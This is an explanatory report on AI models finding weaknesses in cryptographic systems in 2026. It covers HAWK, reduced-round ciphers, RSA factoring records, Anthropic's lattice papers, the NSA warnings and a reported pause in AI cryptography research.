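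Wise was unimpressed and pointed out that careful Bitcoin owners have always avoided using an address twice. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, recommended in 2008 using a new pair of keys for every transaction for privacy, and anyone who followed that advice is already protected.

Drake also hoped that Nakamoto's coins would protect smaller investors for a while. They are worth a fortune and some of their public keys are visible, so a thief might take them first, which would alert everybody else. But this assumes a thief who doesn't mind attention. Nakamoto's coins are among the most closely watched in the world, so the quiet thief in TBPN's argument would leave them alone.

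Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, disagreed with Drake about the timing. He didn't recommend that anyone "scramble to move their funds to new wallets today", though he took the risk seriously and wanted people to rely less on cryptography that either quantum computers or AI might break. Other experts also told Roberts's readers, in effect, to wait, because they considered the move too drastic for now. A rushed migration is also dangerous because people mistype addresses, lose new keys and fall for fraudsters who offer to help. If even one owner in a hundred lost everything that way, the losses would be a substantial part of what the migration was meant to save.

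### A 95% chance that everything is fine

Haseeb Qureshi of Dragonfly, a cryptocurrency investment firm, replied to the alarm with a post called "Against Cryptographic Doomerism". According to Roberts, Qureshi put the chance that "everything is totally fine" at 95%. This is a personal estimate, and its meaning depends on the period it covers and what counts as fine.

Even if Qureshi is right, a 5% chance of disaster is large. Somebody with $10,000 in coins and a 5% chance of losing all of it faces an average loss of $500, so it would be worth paying quite a lot for a precaution that worked. Qureshi evidently agrees, because the same post calls for urgent changes to how blockchains operate. He wants them to make decisions faster, even if that means less decentralisation, the principle that no small group should be in charge. He also wants them to require an additional signature system, which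 would let a blockchain recover if AI broke the current one.

Roberts calls this backup clunky and doesn't know whether it would work. Signatures built from hash functions would fit the description. They don't depend on factoring, elliptic curves or lattices, but the smallest in the current US standard for them is nearly 8,000 bytes, compared with about 70 for the signatures Bitcoin uses now. Every computer that keeps a full copy of the ledger would have to store them.

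Roberts was encouraged that the markets had barely moved by 12 October, and took this as a sign that there was still time to decide. But stable prices show only that traders weren't expecting an attack soon, and most traders have no special knowledge of elliptic curves. If blockchains adopt a backup, owners will have to register for it while the present signatures still work, because once somebody can forge them, a signature no longer proves who owned the coins.

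## Has AI found weaknesses in real cryptographic systems?

Yes, but none of the published findings lets anybody read properly encrypted messages. They concern a signature scheme that nobody had deployed, weakened versions of common ciphers, RSA keys that were already too short, and an attack that would take far too many resources to run. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had also found weaknesses in cryptography that now protects the internet. Some people had warned in October that AI would find such weaknesses. The companies haven't named the affected systems, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

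### A lattice problem that stayed hard

OpenAI listed lattice cryptography among the fields covered by its ten August results, but the lattice result isn't an attack. It concerns the problem of finding the grid point closest to a given point in n dimensions. The problem gets easier if you accept a grid point somewhat further away, and researchers want to know how much further away it can be before the problem becomes easy. OpenAI's model proved that the problem is still hard if you accept a point n^c times as far away as the closest one, for some fixed c above zero. Earlier proofs had covered only factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of n.

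Lattice-based encryption relies on larger approximation factors than researchers expect a theorem of this kind to reach. For factors above about √n (20 in 400 dimensions), a computer can quickly check evidence for either a "yes" or a "no" answer, as with factoring, so the problem is probably not NP-hard. The theorem did not weaken any cryptographic system, but it gives cryptographers only mild reassurance.

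### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for such schemes in 2022, and HAWK had reached NIST's third round after two years of expert review. On 28 July Anthropic published an attack on HAWK. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

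The expected number of steps needed to recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version the designers had published as a challenge, fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At that size the attack runs in a few hours, so anyone can check that it works. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, but their keys would have to be twice as long to provide the intended security. HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and longer keys would have removed most of it. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

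The attack needed little new mathematics. Matthew Green wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* that it extends well-known tools by applying them more thoroughly than before, which he considered the sort of thing AI excels at. The researcher who worked with Claude was not an expert on lattices and mostly kept the project organised. One of the AI agents dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

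Two years of review is short compared with the half-century people have spent on RSA, and candidates can fail late. Anthropic gives the example of SIKE, an earlier candidate that turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. But Green thought too few people had ever studied even the older problems, including RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

### Ciphers with rounds removed

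Cryptographers often attack versions of a cipher that have fewer rounds of scrambling, to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Anthropic published one result of this kind alongside the HAWK attack and briefly described others.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Best earlier attack | Claude's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 | Needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages | As many messages, but 200 to 800 times faster |
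| LEA | 13 of 24 | 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ steps | Under 2³⁰ messages and under an hour on a desktop |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | Over 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages and 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical, but Anthropic gave no figures |

None of these attacks works on the full version of its cipher. The one on AES isn't practical even for seven rounds, because the attacker would need the key's owner to encrypt about 4 × 10³¹ messages chosen by the attacker. Green called it a small increment on work from 2013. The attack on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, is a much bigger change, since it turns a calculation that nobody could have carried out into one that takes less than an hour. Full LEA has 11 more rounds than the version attacked.

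Claude ended its first runs on AES by saying there was nothing easy to find, because "this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". The researcher had to tell the model several times to look for something new before it found the improvement. Two people then spent nearly a month verifying the result.

### Two factoring records in 16 days

RSA is widely used, but the numbers that people factored in September were challenge numbers published long ago to measure researchers' progress, not anyone's keys. The public record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com reports that Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude.

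This was engineering work that relied on a decades-old method. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, which AI companies own in large numbers, and used machines that were otherwise idle. By the standard estimate of the method's running time, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one.

Weis said that many organisations with data centres full of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. By the same estimate, that takes about 30 times as much work as his record. Websites stopped using keys that short about a decade ago, but some old equipment still relies on them, and its owners have reason to worry. A 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would take about 35 billion times as much work as the record, so better software for the old method won't be enough to break one.

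### Anthropic's four lattice papers

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, with results found by an internal research version of Claude and proofs in Lean. Three of the papers support the security of lattice-based encryption, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The fourth describes a new quantum attack on the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of NIST's post-quantum standards. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures.

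People already use these standards. About 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of the web, relies on ML-KEM. Most of that traffic combines ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker would have to break both.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose grids follow a repeating algebraic pattern. Their keys are short because they only have to describe the part that repeats. The smallest ML-KEM public key is 800 bytes, while FrodoKEM, a scheme without such a pattern, needs nearly 10,000. But the pattern can also give attackers something to exploit, and the new algorithm exploits it. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential for large enough inputs.

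Anthropic had sent the papers on 16 November to several cryptographers, who belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls the scale of the attack "galactic". The attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, to break even the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks are also far from practical, but they need vastly fewer operations, so the new attack doesn't currently make anyone's key easier to break.

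The attack's theoretical speedup over older attacks also depends on increasing the size of each structured block of the lattice. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size fixed at 256 and add blocks to increase security, and the computing resources the attack needs rise steeply with the number of blocks.

Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream lattice systems with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence for the security of the unstructured systems. But a footnote mentions separate attacks on structured lattices with ordinary computers. These attacks use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and take slightly less than exponential time. They seem to be the closest that October's refutations have come to encryption in use. The group doesn't estimate how much computation the attacks would need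 or say that they endanger the standards.

Cryptographers agreed that there was no immediate danger, but some were much more worried about the long term. A few hours before the papers came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that some of the main post-quantum systems "are not really 'post-quantum' at all". He was judging from the title and assuming the result was correct. Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explained that the algorithms don't break lattice-based cryptography. Both are right, because a problem with a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm isn't hard for quantum computers in the theorist's sense, even if no machine could ever run that algorithm on a real key.

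Aaronson expects people to improve the algorithm, and CIRG thinks it reasonable to expect improvements soon. But nobody knows whether these improvements will ever make the standards easier to break. When NIST chose structured lattices in 2022, Aaronson asked people "why dance on the ledge?" when they could accept longer keys and have less structure to worry about. He says he never got an answer that fully made sense to him. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its long-term confidence in structured lattices had fallen, though it still ranked both standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available.

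CIRG recommends that organisations keep switching to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. It advises them to choose the highest security level they can and to combine schemes based on different mathematics. It also wants NIST to standardise more alternatives, even if they are less efficient. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, argues for hash-based systems on the grounds that they have fewer patterns for AI to spot. He runs a company built on hash-based methods, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the case for using a variety of schemes doesn't depend on his argument.

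The group also asked AI companies to report which systems had resisted attack and how hard the companies had tried to break them.

### How the rumours grew

By the time the papers appeared, many people believed that AI had broken the internet's encryption. Martin dates the start of the rumours to about two weeks earlier, which is roughly when Anthropic began showing its papers to cryptographers.

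In the last full week of November, Aaronson mentioned unpublished "bombshells" on his blog, and the rumours reached a much larger audience. When readers asked about them, he replied that he had "heard meowing from the bag" and was almost certain there was a cat in it, which referred to the lattice result. He had also heard other rumours, which he compared to venomous snakes and live Ebola in the bag, and could neither confirm nor dismiss them. He knew nothing specific about an imminent danger to current encryption.

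Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that *Nature* published a story on 26 November speculating about a devastating breakthrough. Then a cryptic post pointed people to CIRG's new website, which listed eminent cryptographers and promised a statement. Knodel finds it somewhat ironic that a group formed to give measured advice fed the speculation.

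Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, published a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known the title without revealing it at the time. Michael DeBono then used two AI models to guess titles until one title produced the same hash. The hash function worked as it should, but it can't protect a secret that somebody can guess.

Deccan Chronicle's *AI Math Breakthroughs Raise Fears Of Cracking Encryption* (2026) reports that the rumours mostly concerned RSA. Martin calls the claims that AI had broken RSA false, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a "very significant" result, had already said that it didn't concern RSA. The lattice attack can't decrypt anything today. But the vaguer rumour that AI companies were holding back discoveries about encryption in current use was true, and the government confirmed it within two days.

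### The December warnings

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography* that it wasn't clear at first whether the agencies meant the lattice papers.

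A separate notice from the NSA alone sounded more alarming. It called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) says that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They may not conflict, because the NSA was writing for people who run classified and military networks, and it warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. A weakness that nobody can exploit for five years is still a serious problem for secrets that must be kept for twenty, even if it poses no immediate threat to card payments.

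The NSA told those operators to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum encryption, ahead of a 1 January deadline in its own rules that Otto (2026) describes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. It also told them to find and remove several methods that the government doesn't approve for these networks, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use. The government hadn't approved any of those methods before the discoveries either, and the NSA doesn't say in its guidance that anyone has weakened them.

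Sabin (2026) points out in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly. Bitcoin's price, which had barely changed after the October release, fell sharply.

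Three days later, on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the government's warning referred to these findings. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software update can't fix them. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers, and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

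Nobody has said publicly how far security fell or how much of the mathematics was new. The proposed remedy is to switch to post-quantum standards, which replace public-key systems such as RSA and elliptic curves but not AES. If switching solves the problem, the weaknesses are probably in one or more of the older public-key systems. The NSA also suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where an upgrade isn't possible yet, so it probably doesn't believe that RSA is completely broken. Neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed these inferences.

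The companies' plans suggest they take the problem seriously. Both had expected their switch to post-quantum encryption to take several more years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. An executive order in June set the US government's deadlines for its most important systems at 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures.

### The reported pause

Most of what the public knows about events behind the scenes comes from anonymous sources. On 3 December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, says the request came some weeks earlier, before the rumours about RSA. He also cites a Financial Times report that unpublished findings, not the lattice papers,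 had prompted the NSA's warning. The companies confirmed this last point in their statement of 5 December.

Two more reports appeared on 6 December. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote for Axios that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not cracked it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, and VandeHei couldn't establish whether all of them had. He dates the private conversations to the summer, so if he is right, they began before OpenAI's October release, from which cryptography was noticeably absent.

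Reuters went further in a story that Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two sources said all three companies had paused. Google had practically stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October. That is hard to reconcile with the lattice papers, unless Anthropic had finished the research before October or the pause covered only attacks on systems in use.

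According to the same two people, the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let the agency see any important finding first. It might also limit what ordinary customers can do with AI models in this area. Geo News says Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA, Google and Anthropic didn't respond to Reuters' questions, and OpenAI referred Reuters to the joint statement.

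That statement doesn't mention a pause, but says both companies have restricted access to their findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like a polite objection to the NSA's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sounded more willing on a podcast broadcast on 6 December, where he came closer than anyone else to confirming the arrangement on the record. He said that who sees such work, and when, was a decision that the government "correctly has decided they get to make".

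The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of the unnamed sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, thinks the gap is closer to a year and supports letting the government decide. But he warns that models keep improving during a pause, so attacks get easier to find while defenders learn nothing about which systems will fail.
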